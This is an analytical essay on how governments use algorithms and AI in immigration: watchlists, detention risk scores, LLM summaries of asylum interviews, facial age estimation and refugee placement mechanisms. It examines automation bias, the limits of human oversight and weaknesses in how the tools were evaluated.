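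Another British case shows that officials who spot an error may be unable to correct it. In October 2024, the Home Office replaced its border watchlist system with one called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and border staff had no dedicated way to report a mistake. They were also told to leave personal information out of any report, which made it virtually impossible to identify the incorrect record. In ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Some travellers were wrongly held for extra checks. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, and by March 2026 it had removed around 5,000 incorrect records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

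### When the right answer is not on the menu

The Home Office used the other tool in Privacy International's complaint to review people it was tracking by GPS as a condition of immigration bail. A caseworker entered the person's details, and the software calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time on an ankle tag. The caseworker could not shorten that time on the grounds that the score was too high. The software then recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker that requires a fingerprint several times a day. It never recommended ending the tracking, and the forms it generated had no text for doing so.

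The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, and tracking ended in 0.9% of cases. Privacy International cites this as evidence of poor oversight. Tracking could also have been justified in nearly every case, and we can't tell which explanation is right because the form lacked the option. The quality checks also favoured tracking, since a checker could send back a decision to loosen it but could only give feedback afterwards on a decision to keep the tag. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. A letter from May 2024 nevertheless mentions an automated recommendation in one person's case.

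US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to rate how dangerous people are and how likely they are to abscond, and to recommend whether to detain them. Officers can override the recommendation, and Koulish and Calvo (2021) study these overrides in *The Human Factor*. Reuters reported in *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home* (2018) that ICE changed the software in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release. Officers could still release people, but only by going against the software or deciding without its support.

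*Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit over ICE's New York office, cited figures from before and after the edit to the software's list of possible recommendations. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people whom the software rated as low risk. Over roughly the next two years, it released 3%. The new administration also wanted more detention, so the edit doesn't explain the whole drop. But a review of each officer's overrides would have missed the main decision, which was to edit the list.

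### What experiments have found

These details may matter despite automation bias. Experiments have had mixed results, but they don't suggest that people who trust machines will defer whatever the screen looks like.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a personnel decision with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other information. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, or in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. This doesn't show that they checked the advice properly, because they may have deferred too much to both sources.

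The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a person from an ethnic minority, whoever had made it. The civil servants in the third experiment did not do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made them wary. Alajak and colleagues recount that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused more than 43,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, many of them with a migration background. If so, this wariness may fade as officials forget the scandal.

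Selective acceptance matters greatly in asylum decisions. An official who accepts every warning about young men from one country but carefully checks warnings about everyone else will have an override rate that looks acceptable, while adding prejudice to the software's errors.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a larger study from the European Commission's research centre, found that reviewers may not notice a biased tool. In the study, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow its advice as those advised by one designed to be fair. This may be because discrimination, like a harmful matching, can be seen only across many cases.

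The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to each child. A technical fault made some scores wrong, which created an unplanned test of the staff. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

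The hotline staff had their own information about the case, which participants in laboratory studies usually lack. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records. If that explains the difference, the Dutch interviewer is much better placed to catch a bad suggestion than the colleague who picks from the list, and an IPIC caseworker who opens only the summary tabs is worse placed. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved asylum or placement officials, but COA could test it cheaply by letting interviewers make the final choice in some offices.

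### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight of them can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They struggle to judge how good a prediction is, and their overrides often make results worse or more biased.

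Green's second claim is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it gives false assurance. An agency can adopt a dubious tool and point to the official at the end of the process as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that official rather than on the people who bought or designed the tool. The Home Office gives this kind of assurance when it answers criticism of IPIC by saying that staff can always reject a recommendation.

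Green would move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that decision and show with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's first claim may be too broad. The Allegheny staff did recognise bad scores, so oversight can work where officials know the case. Green could accept this, since his proposal would let an agency with evidence like Allegheny's rely on its staff.

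Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people do other jobs in these systems besides catching errors. They can explain a decision, slow a process down, or give the person concerned someone to talk to. An official who never improves a placement might still be worth having if a family leaves the interview feeling that somebody listened. That seems right, but an agency that employs an official for this reason should say so, and not present the official as a check on the software.

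A harder problem for Green is that institutions fail too. Privacy International's complaint has been with the regulator for more than fifteen months, and much of the evidence it needed was redacted. Democratic approval also offers less protection to people who can't vote, since a parliament might approve a tool that detains too many foreigners. Public review would have to be combined with legal limits and some say for the people affected. Still, none of these objections answers Green's demand for evidence that human review works before an agency relies on it, and neither COA nor the Home Office has published any.

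### Counting what reviewers catch and what they spoil

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers overrule 70. They catch 30 of the wrong recommendations, but also reverse 40 that were right. The number of errors after the review is

100 − 30 + 40 = 110.

The agency would have made fewer mistakes without the reviewers. Its statistics would look healthy, though, with an override rate of 7% and 30 real errors to show to anyone who asked whether the safeguard worked. A second office with the same software and the same override rate could be doing excellent work:

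| | Overruled | Wrong ones caught | Right ones reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| First office | 70 | 30 | 40 | 110 |
| Second office | 70 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and r the share of right ones that they reverse. Review reduces errors only if

c × w > r × (1 − w).

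In the first office, c is 30 out of 100 and r is 40 out of 900, or about 4.4%. Reviewers there reverse fewer than one in twenty correct recommendations, but correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so reviewers introduce more errors than they catch. If 200 of the software's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewers would catch 60 errors and introduce about 36, and errors would fall from 200 to 176. They would break even if about 13% of recommendations were wrong. Reviewers who were useful when a tool was new can therefore become harmful as it improves, even if they work the same way.

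Counting errors this way gives them all equal weight, but they are seldom equally serious. If the recommendations are to detain people, the 30 catches prevented 30 wrongful detentions, and the 40 mistakes left free 40 people whom the government could lawfully have detained. Review is worth having if a wrongful detention is more than a third worse than a mistaken release, and most people would say it is much worse than that. By that judgment, review would do more harm than good if the recommendations were to release people, because it would prevent 30 mistaken releases but cause 40 wrongful detentions.

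An agency can't get c or r from its log of overrides, because the log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong. It can estimate c by planting errors, provided that somebody intercepts them before they affect anyone. The test has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%, while catching 60 of 200 narrows the range to roughly 24% to 37%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An official who catches a recommendation to house a family of six in a single room may still miss that the software has underrated a nurse.

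To estimate r and w, the agency can draw a random sample of cases, including both accepted and overruled recommendations, and have a second official decide them afresh without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The second official also makes mistakes, so it would be better to have two independent reviewers who then discuss the cases on which they differ. That is expensive, but only the sample needs review. The Home Office already re-examines some asylum decisions, so it has people who could do this for IPIC.

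Placement needs a different test, because there is seldom one right region for a family. Researchers could randomly assign families to three groups. The software would choose the region for the first, a caseworker would choose for the second, and a caseworker who sees the software's suggestions would choose for the third. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether caseworkers improve on the software's choices, and comparing it with the second would show whether the software's suggestions improve caseworkers' choices. The Swiss trial could not show either, because officers nearly always followed the recommendation and there was no group in which they chose on their own.

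Such a trial would also have to measure more than employment. If an interviewer sends the widow to Groningen and she takes two months longer to find work, the override would look like a mistake judged by employment alone. Whether it was a mistake depends partly on how much she values living near her sister, so researchers would have to ask her.

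## When AI prepares the evidence an official reads

Counting good and bad overrides works only when the software makes a recommendation. British caseworkers use two AI tools on asylum claims, and neither makes recommendations. Each writes text about the applicant's interview or country, which the caseworker reads before deciding the claim. A caseworker can therefore make a wrong decision because of the software without it appearing in a log of overrides.

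### The two British tools

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to write a short summary of the main asylum interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, reads the summary and writes the decision. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt that tells the model what to pick out. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, it said that it does not use AI to produce the transcript.

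The Asylum Policy Search tool lets caseworkers ask about conditions in an applicant's country. It finds relevant passages in the Home Office's country policy notes and writes an answer. Every caseworker has had access to it since July 2025. The notes condense reports by other people, so Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls the answers summaries of summaries.

Both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, according to Open Rights Group. Johari (2026), writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, distinguishes generative models from search engines. A search engine shows the reader an existing passage, while a generative model writes a new one, and its training and instructions affect what it includes.

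*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group published in March 2026, collects research on how such rewriting goes wrong. Models sometimes invent facts, neglect the middle of a long text, misjudge which details matter, or miss what a speaker implies. They also tend to be less accurate about cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. Most of these studies date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since, but GPT-4o was also released that year.

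The wording of a caseworker's question also affects what the search tool returns. Suppose a country note explains that ordinary members of an opposition party are rarely in danger but that local organisers often are. If an applicant organised meetings in her town and the caseworker asks only whether party members are at risk, the tool may return the part about ordinary members and omit the part about organisers, which applies to her.

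### How one missing date could change a decision

An invented applicant, Yusuf, tells his interviewer that police detained him for two days in March after a protest, then released him on condition that he report to them weekly. He did so until 2 September, when a cousin who worked at the courthouse told him that a judge had signed a warrant for his arrest. He flew out on 6 September with his own passport. He mentions the warrant on page 31 of the transcript, when answering a question about his family.

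The summary accurately states that police detained the applicant in March after a protest and released him after two days, and that he remained at his home address and left by air in September on his own passport.

A caseworker who reads an account that omits the date of the warrant will probably wonder why a man afraid of the police stayed at home for six months and then walked through an airport, and will naturally conclude that he wasn't afraid. If the account includes the date, the caseworker can see that he left four days after learning of the warrant, which gave him a new reason to run, and that the airport police may not yet have had his name.

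British law makes this omission especially damaging. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the caseworker first decides whether it is more likely than not that the applicant has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that could attract persecution, and that he does in fact fear persecution. Only if so does the caseworker ask whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution on return, which is an easier test to pass. If the caseworker decides at the first stage that Yusuf isn't afraid, the claim fails before the caseworker considers the warrant, which is the best evidence of what would happen to him on return.

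A caseworker who suspected that the summary had left something out could open the transcript or interview Yusuf again, but nothing in the summary shows that anything is missing. An invented fact would at least appear in the summary, where someone might question it.

Some caseworkers will remember the cousin. In a survey by the chief inspector, Tuckett, 73% of decision makers reported that their unit always or often uses an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also makes the decision. This protects applicants for the same reason that the hotline staff in Allegheny County could spot bad scores. The protection weakens as weeks pass between interview and decision, and caseworkers who tried the summaries said they used them as a refresher. If the summary omits the warrant, a caseworker who uses it to refresh a fading memory may forget that the warrant came up in the interview.

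### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in April 2025 in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*. It chose four decision-making units, two for each tool, because they were available. In each pair of units, some caseworkers had the tool and others worked as usual.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
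| Dates (2024) | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the usual time to review a transcript, so caseworkers must have needed about 72 minutes without the tool and about 49 with it. Of the 37 minutes caseworkers saved with policy search, 12 came before the interview and 25 while they wrote the decision. Caseworkers recorded their own times.

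Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims as usual.

The survey after the first phase drew 26 replies. About three-quarters of those users said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Only 42% (11 people) thought it gave the right amount of information. The second phase drew six replies, which the Home Office left out. Among users of the search tool, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes correctly, but only 54% wanted to go on using it.

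To judge the effect on decisions, checkers used Calibre, the department's quality-assurance system, to examine a sample from each group. Similar shares passed with and without the tools. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse.

### Why the pilots could easily have missed harm

The biggest problem with that conclusion is that caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that a specialist had approved. The comparison therefore can't show what happens when they see the other 9%, which were withdrawn as faulty. Caseworkers now see every summary, because nobody screens them first.

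The pilot also had too few cases to reliably detect changes in decision quality. The Home Office didn't publish the size of the sample it checked, so the estimates here assume it checked all 334 cases with summaries and all 95 without. Checking fewer would have made changes harder to detect. In Tuckett's figures for the year to March 2025, which covers the whole pilot period, about half of sampled decisions were satisfactory. The tool would have had to change that share by around 16 percentage points for the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Another 7% of that year's decisions were unsatisfactory and probably wrong. If the summaries had doubled that figure to 14%, the pilot would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the increase.

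A quality checker would also have to read page 31 of the transcript to notice that the summary left out the warrant. The legal opinion argues that the pilot should have measured how many of the relevant facts in each transcript appeared in the summary. That seems right, and it would have taken little extra work, since the specialists were already comparing the summaries with the transcripts.

The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users of the summaries, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced a decision. People are poor judges of this kind of influence, and a caseworker who never saw the warrant could truthfully give the same answer. Logs of whether caseworkers opened the transcript, and for how long, would have been better evidence.

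None of this shows that the summaries did harm. The evaluation describes the pilots as small-scale and the units as unrepresentative. It recommends fixing the known limitations before any full rollout, monitoring closely in the early stages, and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards.

Later evidence on the search tool is mixed. In Tuckett's July 2025 survey, 138 decision makers rated the AI tools they had used, which for most of them meant policy search. Just over half agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. Although the search tool is supposed to save 37 minutes a case, only 40% agreed that the AI tools had made them more productive, and 28% disagreed.

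### Checks since the rollout

The summarising tool went live on 27 April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the best figures on its performance since then, taken from freedom-of-information replies. Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%, and the figures don't account for the other 19. A second reviewer looked at 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and failed 30 of them. If the second reviewer's verdicts are used, the failure rate was nearer 15%.

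Open Rights Group points out that errors are more common than in the pilot. Either rate is higher than the pilot's 9%, but the two tests used different standards. In the pilot, a specialist could reject a summary just for missing information. Specialists now score five criteria, and a summary can fail on only two: whether it is useful for understanding the case and whether it is consistent with the transcript. Relevance covers whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on relevance, so Yusuf's could pass.

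The Home Office hasn't released the number of summaries written between April and July, but Illingworth estimates it at around 70,000, so the 203 that were checked make up about 0.3%. That sample is large enough to show that faults are common, but it does almost nothing for the applicants whose summaries were not in it. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If anything like 15% of summaries were faulty, caseworkers either missed nearly all of them or did not report them.

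In October 2026 the Home Office told WIRED that it had "already committed to publishing updated evaluations" of the rollout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Ministers had earlier promised further evaluations and equality assessments "in due course". As of 5 December 2026 the Home Office appears to have published no updated evaluation, so the 2024 pilots remain the only published test of either tool's effect on decisions. The chief inspector, who is choosing what to inspect next year, has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools.

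The tools may soon affect people who already have protection. The government plans to review refugees' status regularly under a new "core protection" route, and in an answer published by the UK Parliament, a minister listed both tools among the efficiencies the government will build on.

### The legal opinion and the government's reply

Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote the opinion for Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools. It isn't a ruling, and they had to rely on the little information that was public. They don't think using a summary undermines a decision if the caseworker also properly considers the whole transcript. They also don't argue that AI has no place in asylum work, or that caseworkers have handed their decisions over to software.

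The law requires a caseworker to consider all the relevant evidence. A caseworker who relies on a summary that leaves out something relevant has not done this, and a court could quash the refusal. A refusal based on a factual mistake in the summary could also be challenged. The barristers add that, before adopting the tools, the Home Office had a duty to find out how accurate they were and whether simpler methods would work. They also think the department is probably acting unlawfully by not telling applicants about the tools.

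The government says the situation the barristers fear shouldn't arise. In an April 2026 answer to Parliament, published on Parallel Parliament, Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The Home Office told WIRED that the tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information.

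The barristers find it hard to see how the tool could save any time if caseworkers still read everything, and conclude that caseworkers must be relying on the summaries to some extent. They may be right, but caseworkers could also save the 23 minutes while still reading everything. The Home Office describes the tool as a way to get to know a case or become familiar with it again. A caseworker who interviewed someone a month ago might otherwise skim the transcript to recall the story, then read it again to write the decision. A summary could replace the skim. The pilot recorded minutes but not pages read, so it can't show which explanation is true, but the Home Office could find out using data from its own systems.

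*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that caseworkers have no duty to check the tools' output against the source. This doesn't contradict the minister, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript with the summary's version already in mind and never compare the two. The routine quality check wouldn't catch a bad summary either, because it covers the evidence and the decision but not the summary.

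One criticism in the barristers' opinion looks mistaken because it assumes that policy search, like the summaries, gives no references to its sources. Pilot users reported that the tool supplied sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, and its designers intended caseworkers to open the full country note. The search tool is therefore easier to check than the summariser, although Open Rights Group found that nobody checks the quality of the text it generates. The Home Office logs every question, so it could at least look for leading ones.

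### Chatbots without permission

Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that caseworkers had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office had given staff Copilot for other work but doesn't permit it in asylum interviews or decisions. Managers said they had dealt with the instances. The inspection report doesn't include the number of instances or any information about whether the claims were reopened.

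In the inspectors' survey, 38 of 252 decision makers (15%) said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones as part of an interview or decision. That figure could be too high, because some may have meant something harmless, or too low, because some may have been reluctant to admit using a banned tool in an official survey. The people who answered also weren't a random sample.

A decision letter is supposed to record why the official disbelieved the applicant. If the official decides first and then asks a chatbot for reasons, the letter may contain fluent reasons that the official never had. The applicant then appeals against those reasons, and the tribunal has no way to tell that they were not the official's. The approved tools at least leave a record on the department's systems.

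The survey suggests why a ban isn't enough. In it, 86% of decision makers disagreed that their targets were set at the right level, and half said they didn't regularly meet them. Those who leave the job typically leave after about 11 months, so at any time many decision makers are still learning to write a refusal. A tired, inexperienced official with 40 pages of transcript and a deadline will be tempted to use a free chatbot. Managers who want to stop officials from using chatbots probably have to change the deadline.

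### Estimating age from a face

British immigration officers are due to use age-estimation software from 2027. The software learns from millions of pictures of people whose ages are known, using features such as skin texture, lines around the eyes and bone structure. The Week's *The UK's AI experiment on children seeking asylum* explains that it gives a range of likely ages, such as "most likely between 17 and 21", rather than a single age such as "18".

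The Week also describes a leaked report that the Home Office had tried to withhold. The report found particularly high error rates for girls from sub-Saharan Africa. The software misjudged their ages by 4.6 years on average, so it could take a 14-year-old for an adult. It was least accurate for people from countries such as Eritrea and Sudan, where many small-boat arrivals come from. The report also warned that the strain of the journey can make people look older. A separate audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the technology classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults.

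An error of 4.6 years matters because the disputed cases are close to 18. An agency could allow for mistakes by treating people as adults only when their estimated age is well above 18. To protect a girl who is almost 18 from an overestimate of 4.6 years, the threshold would have to be about 22 and a half, and a larger error could still lead the agency to treat her as an adult. The software would then be of little help with people who look between 18 and 22, the cases where officers most need it.

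The Home Office says that the tool will be an additional source of information and "does not replace or overrule human judgment". Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch finds little reassurance in that because of automation bias. A caseworker who doubts a summary can check the transcript, but an officer who doubts an age estimate can only look at the face again, already knowing the estimate.

Officers who judge age by eye also make mistakes, and the government's case for the software depends partly on how bad those mistakes are. The error figures above can't settle whether the software helps. Settling it would require testing whether officers who see the estimate classify more people correctly than officers who don't, with separate results for girls from Eritrea and Sudan. If the estimate would mostly add error for these girls, the best safeguard is not to show it. Until such evidence exists,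 an estimate of adulthood shouldn't outweigh a social worker's assessment or a plausible account of a childhood.

### What safeguards would cost in time

Better safeguards are available for the interview summaries, but most of them use up part of the 23 minutes. The time estimates below are illustrative and assume a summary of 20 statements, half a minute to look up each one, and 72 minutes for a specialist to read a transcript and compare it with the summary.

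| Safeguard | Minutes per case | Saving left | Would it catch Yusuf's warrant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each statement to its passage, and check them all | 10 | 13 | Probably not |
| Interviewer writes a short account before opening the summary | 5 | 18 | Possibly, if the interviewer noticed it |
| Specialist checks one summary in ten | 7 | 16 | One time in ten |
| Caseworker reads the whole transcript closely | Up to 23 | As little as 0 | Probably |
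| Specialist checks every summary, as in the pilot | 72 | None; 49 minutes lost | Probably |

Links to the source passages would let officials catch invented and distorted facts. The pilot's designers left links out to keep the software simple, but some users complained that the summary hardly saved them any time without references, so adding links might save them more. However, the links would lead only to passages the model included in the summary, so they would not lead an official to the warrant.

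The law already assumes that officials read the transcript closely. This is the only safeguard in the table that gives every applicant a decent chance of having an omission caught without employing a second person. If the AI summary replaces only a preliminary skim, close reading adds no work. If the summary replaces the close reading, requiring officials to do that reading removes the whole saving, which the department was never entitled to make.

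The barristers suggest an index instead. The software would label the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs that mention torture or a warrant, without writing any text of its own. An index can also miss a paragraph, but the caseworker would still read the applicant's words. For the country notes, they suggest clearer headings and rewriting, which would take the department some effort once but no time from individual cases. Nobody has published a trial comparing either suggestion with the AI tools.

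Extra appeals could also cancel out the saving. The opinion cites a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £25, the 23 minutes saved are worth a little under £10, so one extra appeal for every 400 or so summarised cases would wipe out the benefit. A pilot with 334 cases was too small to detect such an increase. By the same calculation, spending ten minutes per case checking links would cover its cost if it prevented about one appeal in every thousand cases.

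## Building refugees' own preferences into placement

GeoMatch's predictions don't account for where refugees say they want to live. In the Dutch procedure, these preferences affect the result only if an interviewer includes them in the draft and a colleague agrees. A government could instead include refugees' preferences in the calculation, so that a family influences the recommendation before any official sees it.

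In an interview published by the Immigration Policy Lab, Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller, two of GeoMatch's developers, give several reasons for considering refugees' preferences in placement. People generally value being able to choose. A refugee may also know something that isn't in the data, such as a friend who could help with finding a job. And people sent somewhere they don't want to live will probably move, which wastes the money spent on settling them. Hainmueller imagines a refugee who has a 15% chance of work in each of ten places but would be much happier in one of them. Choosing that place wouldn't reduce the refugee's chance of work, but software that scores only employment would rate all ten the same.

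Ignoring preferences can also lead people to cancel their asylum applications, as some families did in Finland, according to earlier research cited in *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (Olberg and Seuken, 2022).

### Matching on rankings alone

Preference-based matching in its pure form uses no predictions. Families rank places, and the government decides who has priority when too many want the same one. Priority might go to whoever has waited longest or has the most serious medical need. Deferred acceptance, a procedure better known from school admissions, then works like this:

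1. Each family applies to its first choice.
2. For each place, the software provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to the number of slots, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected family applies to the next place on its list. The software compares the new applicants with those it is holding, and may now reject a family it held earlier.
4. This continues until the software rejects nobody, and the provisional places become final.

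Take three families and three places with one slot each. Family X has waited longest, then Y, then Z.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family X | A | C | B |
| Family Y | A | B | C |
| Family Z | B | C | A |

X and Y both apply to A, and Z applies to B. X has waited longer than Y, so the software holds X in A and rejects Y. Y then applies to B and displaces Z, who has waited less time. Z applies to C, which is free. X ends up in A, Y in B and Z in C.

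Family Z would rather have place B, but a family with higher priority has it. Families also have no reason to lie about their ranking, because applying to a popular place and failing doesn't harm their chances at the next one.

Deferred acceptance does not guarantee any level of employment. Suppose the two families from the earlier example both want A. Family 1 has a score of 0.50 in A and 0.40 in B, and family 2 has 0.45 in A and 0.15 in B. If family 1 has priority, it gets A and family 2 gets B, for a total of 0.65. GeoMatch would make the opposite assignment, for a total of 0.85.

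Someone also has to set the priorities, and towns might want to do it themselves. Hainmueller fears endless negotiations over which towns would have to take the refugees whom others consider undesirable. A national rule such as waiting time avoids that, but choosing one still means deciding who deserves the popular places.

### Letting families choose above a minimum

Avidit Acharya, Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller designed the constrained priority mechanism, which combines the two approaches. The government first sets a minimum for the average predicted outcome, such as the average chance of finding work. The software then takes families one at a time in random order. Each family gets the place it ranked highest among those that have a free slot and still allow the minimum to be met.

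To check whether it is still within reach, the software provisionally puts the family in the place it wants. It then works out the best total that all the families without a fixed place could achieve in the remaining slots. The place is open to the family if

(scores already fixed + this family's score + best total for the others) / number of families ≥ minimum.

If not, the software tries the family's next choice. Families don't have to rank every place. A family that can't have any of the places it ranked waits until the end, when the software places all such families to maximise the average.

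In the two-family example, both families want A and family 1 chooses first. If family 1 takes A, family 2 has to go to B, and the average is (0.50 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.325. If the minimum average is 0.30, family 1 gets A. If the minimum is 0.40, the software rules out A for family 1 and tries B. Family 2 can then have A, and the average is (0.40 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.425, so family 1 goes to B.

One family gets its first choice either way, so the higher minimum only changes which family does. The tradeoff is worse if the families want different places, for example if family 2 prefers B because an uncle there owns a bakery.

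| | Minimum of 0.30 | Minimum of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both families want A | Family 1 gets its wish | Family 2 gets its wish |
| Family 1 wants A, family 2 wants B | Both get their wish | Neither gets its wish |
| Average score | 0.325 | 0.425 |

With the higher minimum, the software swaps two families who were both content with where they were going. Across a thousand such pairs, it would predict that 200 more families have someone in work, but 2,000 families would live somewhere they hadn't chosen. The prediction for family 2 in B also doesn't account for the uncle, who might offer someone a job.

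No data can show whether 200 more families in work are worth 2,000 disappointed ones. The models estimate how far each employment minimum would limit refugees' choices, but choosing a minimum means deciding how much a refugee's wishes should count against the government's interest in employment. That is a political decision, and it belongs more with ministers and parliament, who can be held accountable for it, than with whoever configures the software. Hainmueller describes a government that wants at least 25% of refugees in work and, once it reaches that figure, is happy to let people go where they think best. Another government might set the highest minimum the models allow, leaving families almost no influence, and still say that it takes preferences into account.

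The minimum applies to the average, so it doesn't protect any particular family. With a minimum of 0.30, family 2 can end up in B with a 0.15 chance of work because family 1's better prospects keep the average up. This contradicts the interviewer's suggestion, which Hainmueller accepted, that the minimum would protect refugees who choose a place that is bad for them. Protecting each family would require a separate minimum for each one, which would rule out more choices.

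The order in which families choose also matters. When both families want A and the minimum is 0.30, whoever goes first gets it. The designers suggest that more families might get a place they want if those whose chances differ least between places went first. Family 1, with scores of 0.50 and 0.40, would then always choose before family 2, with scores of 0.45 and 0.15. But the people whose prospects depend most on where they live would choose last.

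To see how the trade-off might look in practice, the designers simulated placements for 561 families who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016. Because nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, the designers used earlier refugees' moves to estimate how likely each family was to leave each place, and assumed it preferred the places it was least likely to leave.

| | One of the family's top three places | Predicted employment |
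|---|---|---|
| Lowest minimums | about 25% | 41% |
| Highest possible minimum | 15% | just under 52% |

Going from one extreme to the other would put roughly eleven more people in every hundred in work, but ten fewer families in every hundred would get a place they favoured. The true loss in employment from respecting preferences is probably smaller, because the winner's curse is strongest when the software maximises employment, so the 52% is likely to be a larger overestimate than the 41%.

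Even when the government required little, three-quarters of the families were not placed in any of their top three locations. Families largely wanted the same places, with an average correlation of 0.67 between one family's ranking and another's. Where a family wanted to live was barely related to where its members were likeliest to find work, with an average correlation of 0.03. Both correlations could be wrong if the method of inferring preferences is flawed. It relies on families moving away, which depends on whether they could afford to leave as well as whether they wanted to. When the designers tried to correct for this, even fewer families got a place they favoured.

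### Giving officials a dial

Olberg and Seuken worked on the same problem independently and proposed two mechanisms for Switzerland, where refugees have only 26 cantons to rank. In both, officials choose what share of the best possible employment total the final assignment must reach, from 0 to 1. At 1, preferences count only when two assignments are equally good for employment, while at 0 employment doesn't count.

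One mechanism, like the constrained priority mechanism, lets families choose in random order. Officials set the share of the best possible total that placements must reach. In the two-family example, the best total is 0.85. If officials set the share at 0.75, the total must reach about 0.64, so family 1 can have A, which gives a total of 0.65. If they set it at 0.9, the total must reach about 0.77, so family 1 goes to B.

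The other mechanism considers all the families at once. It gives each family points according to how high its placement ranks on its list, for example one point for a first choice, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. It then chooses the assignment with the most points among those that meet the employment target. This makes families happier on the whole, but a family can gain by lying. Leaving employment aside, the best assignment for families X, Y and Z puts Y in A, Z in B and X in C, which earns 2.5 points. X and Y both want A most, but X is sent to C because it ranks C second and Y ranks C third. If X claimed to like C least, that assignment would earn only 2.33 points, the same as sending X to A and Y to C, and X would have an even chance of A.

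Olberg and Seuken tested both mechanisms on 20 made-up sets of 100 families. Giving up 10% of total predicted employment multiplied the number of families who got their first choice by about 2.4 with the random order and about 4.3 with the points. In a more realistic version, where families ranked only a few cantons, an average of 7.9 of the 100 families got their first choice when only employment counted. Giving up 10% raised that average to 27.2 with the random order and 41.1 with the points.

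These gains seem large compared with what is lost, but Olberg and Seuken made up the data on families' job prospects and preferences, and mostly assumed that people prefer places where they are more likely to find work. They still found significant gains when they simulated the opposite assumption. In all the simulations, they assumed that families reported their preferences truthfully, which makes the points mechanism look better than it is.

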